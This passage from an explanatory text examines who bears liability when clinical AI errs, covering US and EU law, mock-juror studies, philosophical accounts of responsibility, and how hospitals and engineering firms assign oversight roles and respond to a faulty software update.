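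An expert may be able to get better evidence than these averages by running the updated software on the patient's stored X-ray to see whether it flags the tumour. This is possible only if the hospital has kept the image and the company can supply the right version of the software. The patient would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her outcome.

### Who ends up paying

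Contracts and employment can change who pays, even when a court divides the fault fairly. Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and attributes 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the physician and 20% to the company.

| | Hospital | Physician | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's division of fault | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| The hospital employs the physician and pays her share | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
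| The hospital has also agreed to indemnify the company | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, the company pays nothing for its own fault, so the award gives it no reason to test the next version better. The hospital might have accepted the clause in exchange for a lower price, but a small hospital may have had no choice. The AMA therefore has good reason to object to such clauses, although in this example removing the clause would help only the hospital, not the physician.

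Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, expects disputes over such agreements and defendants blaming one another to complicate patients' lawsuits. In some US states, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, who must then recover the other defendants' shares from them. This protects the patient if one defendant has no money, but also encourages the patient to sue whoever has the best insurance.

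### Suing the company in the United States

Product liability concerns the product rather than the physician's conduct. A patient can argue that the software was defectively designed or came with inadequate warnings. In many states, she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Cohen points out that this is difficult for AI because patients may be unable to find out how the software works internally. In the case of the missed tumour, the company's update might serve as the alternative design, but US courts restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of an earlier defect.

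Several legal doctrines also favour the company. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually meets its duty to warn the patient by warning the physician. Washington's Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. The company in the example did warn the hospital. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's strictest approval process. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, so this protection seldom applies to them.

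Courts have decided few cases on harm from clinical software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found only 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, in healthcare or elsewhere. One of them, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), the Alabama case that Bettelheim mentions, concerned a patient's death after screening for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to physicians.

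That result seems at odds with the view of Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. His view has some support outside medicine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's suicide. But the judge decided only that the claims could go ahead, and the chatbot talked directly to the teenager, with no physician in between.

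Michelle Mello of Stanford, also quoted by Medical Brief, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve these questions. But courts can do so only when someone sues and the case does not settle, so physicians may have to wait years for clear answers.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 will make it easier for European patients to sue the company that developed an AI system. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was negligent. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

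The directive also helps her prove this. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

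In the case of the missed tumour, the effect of the skipped update depends on when the defect arose. If it arose after the sale, the company can argue that it supplied a remedy and had no control over whether the hospital installed it. If the software was already defective when the company sold it, the hospital's failure to update it does not reduce what the company owes the patient, and the company would have to try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The existence of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

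Contract terms cannot limit the patient's rights against the company. She can normally claim for up to ten years after the company puts the product on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period is useful in cancer cases, but because claims can arrive so late, a hospital gets little protection from keeping its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum.

The directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A hospital that only uses a product is not liable under the directive, but it could be if it substantially modified the software. The EU's Court of Justice made the same distinction under the old directive in *Dutrueux* (2011). A heated mattress had burned a boy during surgery at a French hospital, and the court left the hospital's liability to national law.

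In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help patients with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a hospital's failure to follow the instructions for using or monitoring a system led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

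As a result, a patient may find it easier to win against the company that released the update than against the hospital that ignored it. National law can narrow this difference. Germany's civil code, for example, presumes that a treatment provider made an error if the harm came from a risk the provider could fully control, and a court might apply this to a skipped update. The AI Act's duties for deployers could also help a court decide what care a hospital should have taken, but they do not yet apply to the X-ray software.

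### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In the United States, juries often decide whether a physician was negligent. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects this judgement in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care.

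| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the cases it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI detected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI detected it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had found fared much worse than one who worked without AI. When the AI had missed it too, she fared only slightly better than the one without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physician in the X-ray case should therefore not expect much sympathy just because the software agreed with her.

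This gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they believe are false. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag leaves a record that could persuade a jury, while accepting a false flag leads to an unnecessary scan, which seldom results in a lawsuit.

Information about accuracy helped the radiologist most in the brain-bleed case, so her lawyer would want the jury to know how often the software is wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 X-rays, more than four out of five flags were false, which makes it much easier to understand why a physician might dismiss one.

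In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage.

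Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and gave individual opinions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the images and must reach a verdict together. Bernstein and colleagues also asked only about the radiologist, so their results do not show how jurors would divide blame among her, the hospital and the company.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for certain errors by AI. Matthias (2004) made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap*. It has five steps:

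1. People are responsible for what happens only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines meet this condition, because they can predict what the machine will do if someone uses it correctly.
3. A machine that learns follows rules that it has formed from data, and its makers and operators cannot fully predict what it will do.
4. They therefore lack enough control over some of its actions.
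5. Nobody can justly be held responsible for those actions.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The first step resembles Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, and few people would reject it entirely. The third step needs some qualification for medicine, because many medical AI products stop learning before they go on sale and so do not change from one patient to the next. Even so, nobody can predict which tumours the X-ray software will miss.

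The fourth step is the most doubtful. A hospital cannot predict individual errors, but it can use the software's sensitivity to estimate how many to expect. It chose to use the software despite the expected errors, and it decided which patients to include and who would check the images. Someone who knowingly creates a risk can be responsible for it without knowing whom it will harm.

Johnson (2015) makes a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* She argues that complex technology does not inevitably create a responsibility gap. Whether one arises depends on the arrangements people make, and they can refuse to use a system that nobody is prepared to answer for.

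This reply works well for the missed tumour, because the company had identified the weakness and someone at the hospital postponed the update. It works less well if everyone acted carefully. Suppose the hospital had tested and updated the software, the physician had examined the image properly, and the tumour had an appearance nobody had seen before. The hospital could explain why it used the software, but blaming it for this error would be unfair.

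Medicine has always had cases in which a patient is harmed and nobody may be to blame, such as an unforeseeable reaction to a drug. The law can compensate patients without finding anyone at fault, as it does for some vaccine injuries. The EU's directive does this to some extent for defective software, though a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Compensation meets the patient's financial need but does not give them someone to blame.

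### The moral crumple zone

Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

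A fatal 2018 accident in Arizona partly fits her description. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to watch the road, but also criticized Uber for overseeing its drivers inadequately and not addressing automation complacency. The driver bore some blame because she could have put the phone away, but only she faced criminal consequences. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

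The 737 MAX accidents fit this pattern less well. Some investigators wanted more emphasis on the Ethiopian crew's mistakes, but Boeing still faced most of the legal consequences, so blaming an operator in a report does not necessarily protect the manufacturer in court.

For physicians, the jury experiment supports part of Elish's argument, since participants gave the radiologist little credit when the AI had made the same mistake. It does not show that this judgement was unfair, because the radiologist had the image in front of her and could have reported what she saw. A physician who has only a few seconds for each image is much closer to a moral crumple zone. Cigna's medical directors were also much closer to one, if the reports about their working conditions are accurate, although they had not been publicly blamed as individuals in the way Elish describes.

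### Whether clinicians become a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to the law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician who makes the final decision may absorb liability for harm that an AI system helped to cause, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from an electronic component. Suing a clinician for negligence is often simpler for a patient than proving that the software was defective. The clinician or her employer would then have to pursue the software company.

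The Alabama decision supports the first half of this argument, since leaving the final decision to physicians protected the developer. It does not show that liability passed to the physicians, because a patient would still have to prove that they were negligent. Indemnification clauses and the learned intermediary doctrine can also move costs away from companies.

Clinicians seldom pay malpractice damages themselves. In England, a state scheme covers negligence claims against National Health Service hospitals and their staff. American physicians usually have malpractice insurance, often through their employers. "Liability sink" therefore describes hospitals and insurers better than individual clinicians. A claim can still damage a US physician's career, because insurers must report payments made on her behalf to a national database that hospitals check before hiring.

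There are too few court decisions to show how often clinicians bear the liability for AI errors, and settlements are usually confidential. Insurers could provide better evidence by publishing how many claims involve AI, whom patients sued and who paid. The EU's directive should make clinicians in Europe less likely to bear the liability, because it gives patients an easier claim against the company.

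Utah's pilot removes the clinician, who usually absorbs liability, from most decisions. Patients can sue Doctronic, and the AMA's policy on autonomous systems would make the company liable for its AI's mistakes. But suing does little for patients if the company cannot pay, and Utah's contract does not require Doctronic to keep the malpractice insurance it says it has. The AMA's proposal to make insurance compulsory for AI companies would protect these patients better than limiting the liability of physicians who never saw their requests.

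## Assigning the roles inside a hospital and an engineering firm

A court can hold a hospital responsible for postponing an update, but particular people inside the hospital have to install it and warn the radiologists. Norway's Vestre Viken hospital trust had to assign such tasks when it carried out the first large-scale introduction of commercial AI in Norwegian healthcare. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Roles and responsibilities*, the trust appointed "AI radiologists", physicians with special expertise in the AI system their colleagues use.

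### Who does what at Vestre Viken

The trust serves about 500,000 people. Between August and December 2023 it introduced BoneView, software that looks for fractures on X-rays, at its four hospitals and an infirmary. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-year study of the project that included 65 interviews.

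Patients with a suspected fracture used to return to the emergency department, where they often waited several hours for a radiologist to assess their images. Now the radiographer, who takes the X-ray, acts on the software's result. Patients with a positive result (confidence above 90%) go to an orthopaedic specialist, and most of those with a negative result (below 50%) go home. A radiologist decides the cases in between and also reads every image the next day.

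As in phase two of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician therefore checks every case, but often after the patient has left. The trust chose fractures partly because the risk is low. If the software misses a fracture, the hospital can call the patient back the next day. The same arrangement would be dangerous for patients with bleeding in the brain.

In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home immediately, and patients saved about 55 days of waiting in total. If all of that saving went to those 1,500 patients, each saved an average of about 53 minutes. The main aim had been to save radiologists' time, but they saved none. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* adds that the imaging department bore most of the cost, while patients and the emergency department received most of the benefit.

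The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that Norway's government holds the health service responsible for validating AI systems. BoneView had the CE mark that European law requires, but the radiologists had confidence in it only after the hospital trust had tested it on 1,600 of its own images at the first hospital and about 300 at the others. Radiologists helped choose and test the software, but nobody consulted the radiographers, who would be its main users, before it was introduced.

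The radiographers received no extra training or pay for their new responsibilities, which some welcomed and others found stressful. They had to wait one to five minutes for each result. A radiographer may take 60 X-rays in a shift, so a two-minute wait for each adds up to two hours, though some of that time can overlap with other work. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises organizations to assess in advance how a system will change their staff's work and whether staff will need training or new roles. At Vestre Viken, this would have meant starting with the radiographers, who are the first to act on the software's results.

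### The AI radiologist, management and IT

In its general advice, the Directorate calls this kind of specialist a super-user. The super-user explains clinical needs to the technical staff, trains and supports colleagues, and reports faults and limitations. IT and operations staff keep the system running and coordinate updates and logs. Lawyers and specialists in privacy and security check compliance. A manager called the system owner is responsible overall for whether the system is useful, serves the organization's goals and follows its rules. Senior management is responsible for the quality of the service as a whole.

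The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Involve the right expertise* recommends recording such roles in a RACI matrix. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (has final responsibility), consulted and informed. Only one role may have final responsibility in each phase. The table shows part of the Directorate's example.

| | Buying the system | Introducing and testing it | Running it |
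|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Does the work | Has final responsibility | No role |
| System owner | Has final responsibility | Receives information | Receives information |
| AI radiologist | No role | Gives advice | Does the work |
| System manager (IT supplier) | Gives advice | Receives information | Has final responsibility |

Final responsibility passes to someone else twice in this example. The project manager, who knows what went wrong during testing, has no role once the system is running. The AI radiologist has no part in buying the software she will later oversee, although other clinicians are involved.

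The last column is the weakest part. An IT supplier can tell whether the software is running, but not whether it has started to miss fractures in children. Giving the system owner final responsibility during operation would make more sense, and would also fit the Directorate's own description of that role. "Accountable" also means less in such a chart than it does for Bovens, because the chart doesn't show whom the system manager must answer to.

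### A template for oversight

A RACI matrix shows who holds each role, but not what they should look for or when they should act. Gaube and colleagues' template covers these too. An organization first describes the task, the AI system, its users and their work setting. It then describes the purpose of oversight, the overseers, their tools and their place in the organization. Finally, it sets out how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

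The template distinguishes three layers of oversight. The table fills in the details of the researchers' head-scan example.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | The radiologist who reports the scan | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they look at | The software's result beside the scan | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT faults, changes after an update | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims |
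| When | At every scan | Every week or month, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override or ignore the result | Restrict or suspend the software, or have it retrained | Order retraining, restrict use or withdraw certification |

Filling in the template exposed some practical problems. A hospital may send its night-time scans to an outside company that uses different AI software, so the overseers need to know which system produced a result. Radiologists may be unsure when to intervene. Several groups share the power to suspend the software, and the researchers list diffusion of responsibility as a risk, meaning that each group may leave the decision to another.

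The researchers found the same risk in the hiring system with two formally designated overseers, and that example shows how this can happen. The software scores job applicants from recorded interviews, and it may underrate people whose first language is not English because it transcribes their answers badly. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the overall results, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

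In the completed template, the technician and the compliance officers can each stop the software at their own discretion. If one group's scores fall, the technician might warn a compliance officer and consider the matter settled, while the officer waits for the technician's analysis. The employer could prevent this by requiring the technician to stop the software when a group's average score falls by a set amount, and by allowing only a compliance officer to restart it.

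The researchers tested the template in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, by having co-authors with expertise in each field fill it in. The tests showed that specialists can use the template to find gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals that use it catch more errors.

### Responsibilities for two tools

An engineering firm has to fill many of the same roles as a hospital. The table shows one workable way to assign roles for the chest X-ray software and for an AI tool that designs floor beams.

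| Task | Hospital: X-ray software | Engineering firm: beam tool | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the tool | Head of radiology | Head of structural engineering | Little difference |
| Tests it | AI radiologist, on the hospital's past images | Senior engineer, on the firm's past projects | The firm can calculate the right answer, while the hospital may have to wait for later diagnoses |
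| Approves it | Chief medical officer | Technical director | Little difference |
| Trains users | AI radiologist | Senior engineer | Little difference |
| Oversees each use | Physician who signs the report | Engineer who seals the drawings | The engineer must also direct the design |
| Can stop it | Physician for one image, radiologist on duty for the whole hospital | Engineer for one project, technical director for the whole firm | The hospital needs someone at every hour |
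| Tells affected people | Physician tells the patient | Engineer tells the client | The people who will use the building may hear nothing |
| Reviews incidents | Patient safety officer | Senior engineer from another office | A small firm may have to hire an outsider |
| Answers to the regulator | Chief medical officer for the hospital, physician for her own report | Engineer for the sealed drawings, technical director for the firm's policies | Engineering discipline falls mainly on individuals |

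Each role needs a named person and a deputy for holidays and illness. Some tasks should go to different people, because an AI radiologist who also reviewed incidents might have to investigate the quality of her own test. The chief medical officer approves the software because the AI radiologist may be too enthusiastic about a system she has spent months preparing. In a firm of three engineers, one person will hold several roles, but an engineer from another firm can still review a serious incident.

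An experienced user is often a better trainer than the software's developer. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result in their daily work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures.

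### A faulty update on a Friday evening

Suppose an update on a Friday evening stops the X-ray software from flagging anything. In the earlier example of images from a standard machine, the software flagged 116 of every 1,000, or 11.6%. On Saturday a physician reads 15 images and sees no flags. With working software, the chance of this is

0.884¹⁵ ≈ 16%

so she has little reason to be suspicious. But if the whole hospital takes 100 such images that day, the chance that working software flags none of them is

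0.884¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004%

or less than one in 200,000. Someone who sees the day's total would therefore notice the fault almost at once, while each physician might reasonably miss it. This is why the hospital needs systemic oversight as well as a careful physician at every screen.

If the system reports the missing flags to the radiologist on duty, she can switch the software off on Saturday evening. The patient safety officer then arranges for radiologists to reread the day's 100 images. Physicians contact any patients whose results change. On Monday the AI radiologist runs the new version on the images used for testing before the purchase and confirms the fault. The chief medical officer informs the company and, where the law requires it, the authorities. The software stays off until the AI radiologist has tested a corrected version and the chief medical officer has approved it.

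Without a daily count, the fault might go unnoticed until the next monthly review. By then, the hospital would have about 3,000 images to reread, and some patients with a missed tumour would have lost weeks of treatment.

Suppose an update that same evening makes the engineering firm's beam tool treat every beam as if its ends were rigidly fixed. For the beam in the earlier example, it now gives a bending moment of 30 kNm instead of 45 kNm. On Monday an engineer checks the result by hand, finds the error and corrects her drawing. Colleagues in other offices may already have sealed drawings with the same fault, so she has to report it to the technical director, who stops the tool throughout the firm and asks for a list of every project that has used it since Friday.

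The firm can produce this list only if it records which version of the tool each project used. The engineers who sealed the affected drawings then recalculate the beams and tell their clients, and contractors may have to stop work. An engineer from another office reviews why no one tested the update before it went into use. Each engineer may have to answer to the licensing board for her own drawings, even though someone else installed the update.

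A hospital that buys a new AI product should have its incident procedure ready on the first day, because faults can appear soon after a product reaches the market. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

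### What the published guidance recommends

*To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the AMA's eight-step guide, which begins with establishing executive accountability. Senior leaders set priorities and delegate work, advisory councils review the technology, and staff in each specialty help to develop and introduce the tools. This gives AI the support of people who control money and staff, which an AI radiologist may lack. But the leadership group often includes eight executives, from the chief nursing officer to the general counsel. Unless the hospital names one of them as responsible for each system, it may repeat the problem in the hiring example at a higher level.

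The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, training and the confidential reporting of safety incidents. The guidance puts more weight on what happens after launch than the AMA's three tiers do, and shared reports could warn one hospital of a fault another has already found.

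England's rules are more specific about who must be appointed. Under the NHS standard DCB0160, an organization that introduces health software needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risks. The officer oversees a hazard log and a written, evidence-based case that the software is safe to use. A matching standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. The officer's role closely resembles that of Vestre Viken's AI radiologists, but it covers all kinds of health software and focuses more on safety than on daily support. One officer may look after many systems and know each less well.

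The most detailed recent work for engineers is the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). It draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology companies, AI consultancies, insurers, law firms and licensing authorities. The study groups AI risks into eight areas, including technical reliability, professional liability, data and the workforce. It concludes that a firm cannot leave these risks to its IT department.

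All six groups said that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. The institute chose the participants for their experience, so their agreement does not show how common these views are in the profession. The study also found that many firms have adopted AI through individual employees' experiments, often without comprehensive rules. A technical director cannot stop the use of a tool across the firm if nobody has told her that people are using it.

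The study also raises a longer-term problem. Engineers develop judgement partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over some of it. A young engineer who has never calculated a bending moment by hand is less likely to notice that 30 kNm is wrong. Radiologists at Vestre Viken had the same worry about trainees who see fewer routine X-rays. A firm that wants competent overseers in ten years may have to let junior staff do some calculations that its software could do faster.

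A hospital could combine England's qualified safety officer with the AMA's executive support. The officer knows the hazards, while an executive can pay for a test or insist that a popular system stay switched off. An engineering firm already has a qualified person on each project because the law requires one. It more often lacks someone to monitor the same tool across all its projects.

### What happens after launch

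Evidence suggests that hospitals plan the introduction of AI more carefully than its later use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved physicians in development and testing, but no study reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

The title of Yesil's article is stronger than this result supports. Researchers often write about a project soon after launch and may leave out routine monitoring, so the hospitals might have had arrangements that the studies did not mention. Even if the 12 studies were typical, a result of 0 in 12 is compatible with a true share of up to 22%, by the calculation used for Utah's clean samples. The finding does show that anyone who wants to copy a good arrangement will find few descriptions of one.

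Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI for medical images in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Hospitals may have improved since then.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a checklist for NHS providers to two AI deployments. When the systems went live or began their pilots, the organizations had done more of the work on procurement and information governance than on training, local testing, monitoring and rules for stopping. Staff also lacked a clear procedure for when a clinician disagreed with the AI. Two deployments cannot represent a whole health service, and the researchers did not check whether different assessors would give the same scores. But the pattern is plausible,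 because a hospital must have a contract to complete a purchase but can start using software before setting rules for when to stop.

Naming one responsible person does not guarantee good oversight either. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found three approaches at US academic medical centres. Some had explicit procedures for evaluating AI, and some were adapting the procedures they already used for other clinical software. In others, one person decided which models to introduce, without consistent requirements for evaluating them. That person is easy to identify after an incident, but the decisions may depend on their enthusiasm, and their colleagues may not know how to make those decisions after they leave.

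Staff may notice the gaps only when something goes wrong. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders' study largely left accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organizational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* adds that clinicians and patients often use AI outside any formal governance. A physician who asks a public chatbot about a patient has no AI radiologist to consult and leaves no record for the hospital to review.

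### Whether charts and committees change anything

Committees and responsibility charts may add work without making anyone safer. No study discussed here shows that a hospital with such a chart harms fewer patients than one without it. Evidence is scarce even for the products themselves. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), researchers had evaluated effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved. Oversight can also be nominal even when roles are formally assigned, as at Cigna, where a qualified physician signed every refusal.

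Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). If he is right, a chart of roles that only adds another signature will do little. Someone would also have to do what individual clinicians cannot, such as noticing that the whole hospital has had no flags since Friday.

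Patients at Vestre Viken went home sooner because the trust let radiographers act on the software's results, which is some evidence that the assignment of roles can affect patients. The same software would have saved them little time if every patient had still waited for a radiologist. However, the study had no comparison group and does not show that a committee or a chart caused the improvement.

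A chart is more likely to make a difference if it leads to specific controls where people use the system. Ko (2026) argues that general principles for AI in healthcare often fail to reach the point of use, and recommends turning them into controls that staff can observe and auditors can check. A policy that "the hospital regularly monitors performance" gives the staff on duty on a Saturday nothing specific to do. A rule that the system must alert the radiologist on duty if it flags fewer than 3 of the day's 100 images would have caught the faulty update. At the usual flag rate of 11.6%, this rule would produce a false alarm about once in six years, assuming the hospital's mix of patients stays much the same.

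The rule would not catch an update that flags the usual number of images but the wrong ones, so the AI radiologist still has to test each new version on images with known diagnoses. Hospitals also have to choose thresholds for many measures without much evidence. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measures should trigger action and how to monitor a system when diagnoses arrive late.

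The amount of paperwork should depend on the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software version, the important inputs and outputs, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. The purpose is to let an investigator reconstruct what happened, "not indiscriminate defensive documentation". An engineering firm should name a tester and record versions for a tool that designs beams, but it hardly needs a committee for one that tidies the wording of reports.

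Organizations can also test at little expense whether their roles work in practice. A hospital could phone the radiologist on duty at three in the morning, say that the X-ray software has failed, and time how long she takes to switch it off. An engineering firm could ask each office for a list of the projects that used last month's version of the beam tool. If the radiologist does not know that she may stop the software, or an office cannot produce the list, the organization can correct the problem before a real fault occurs.
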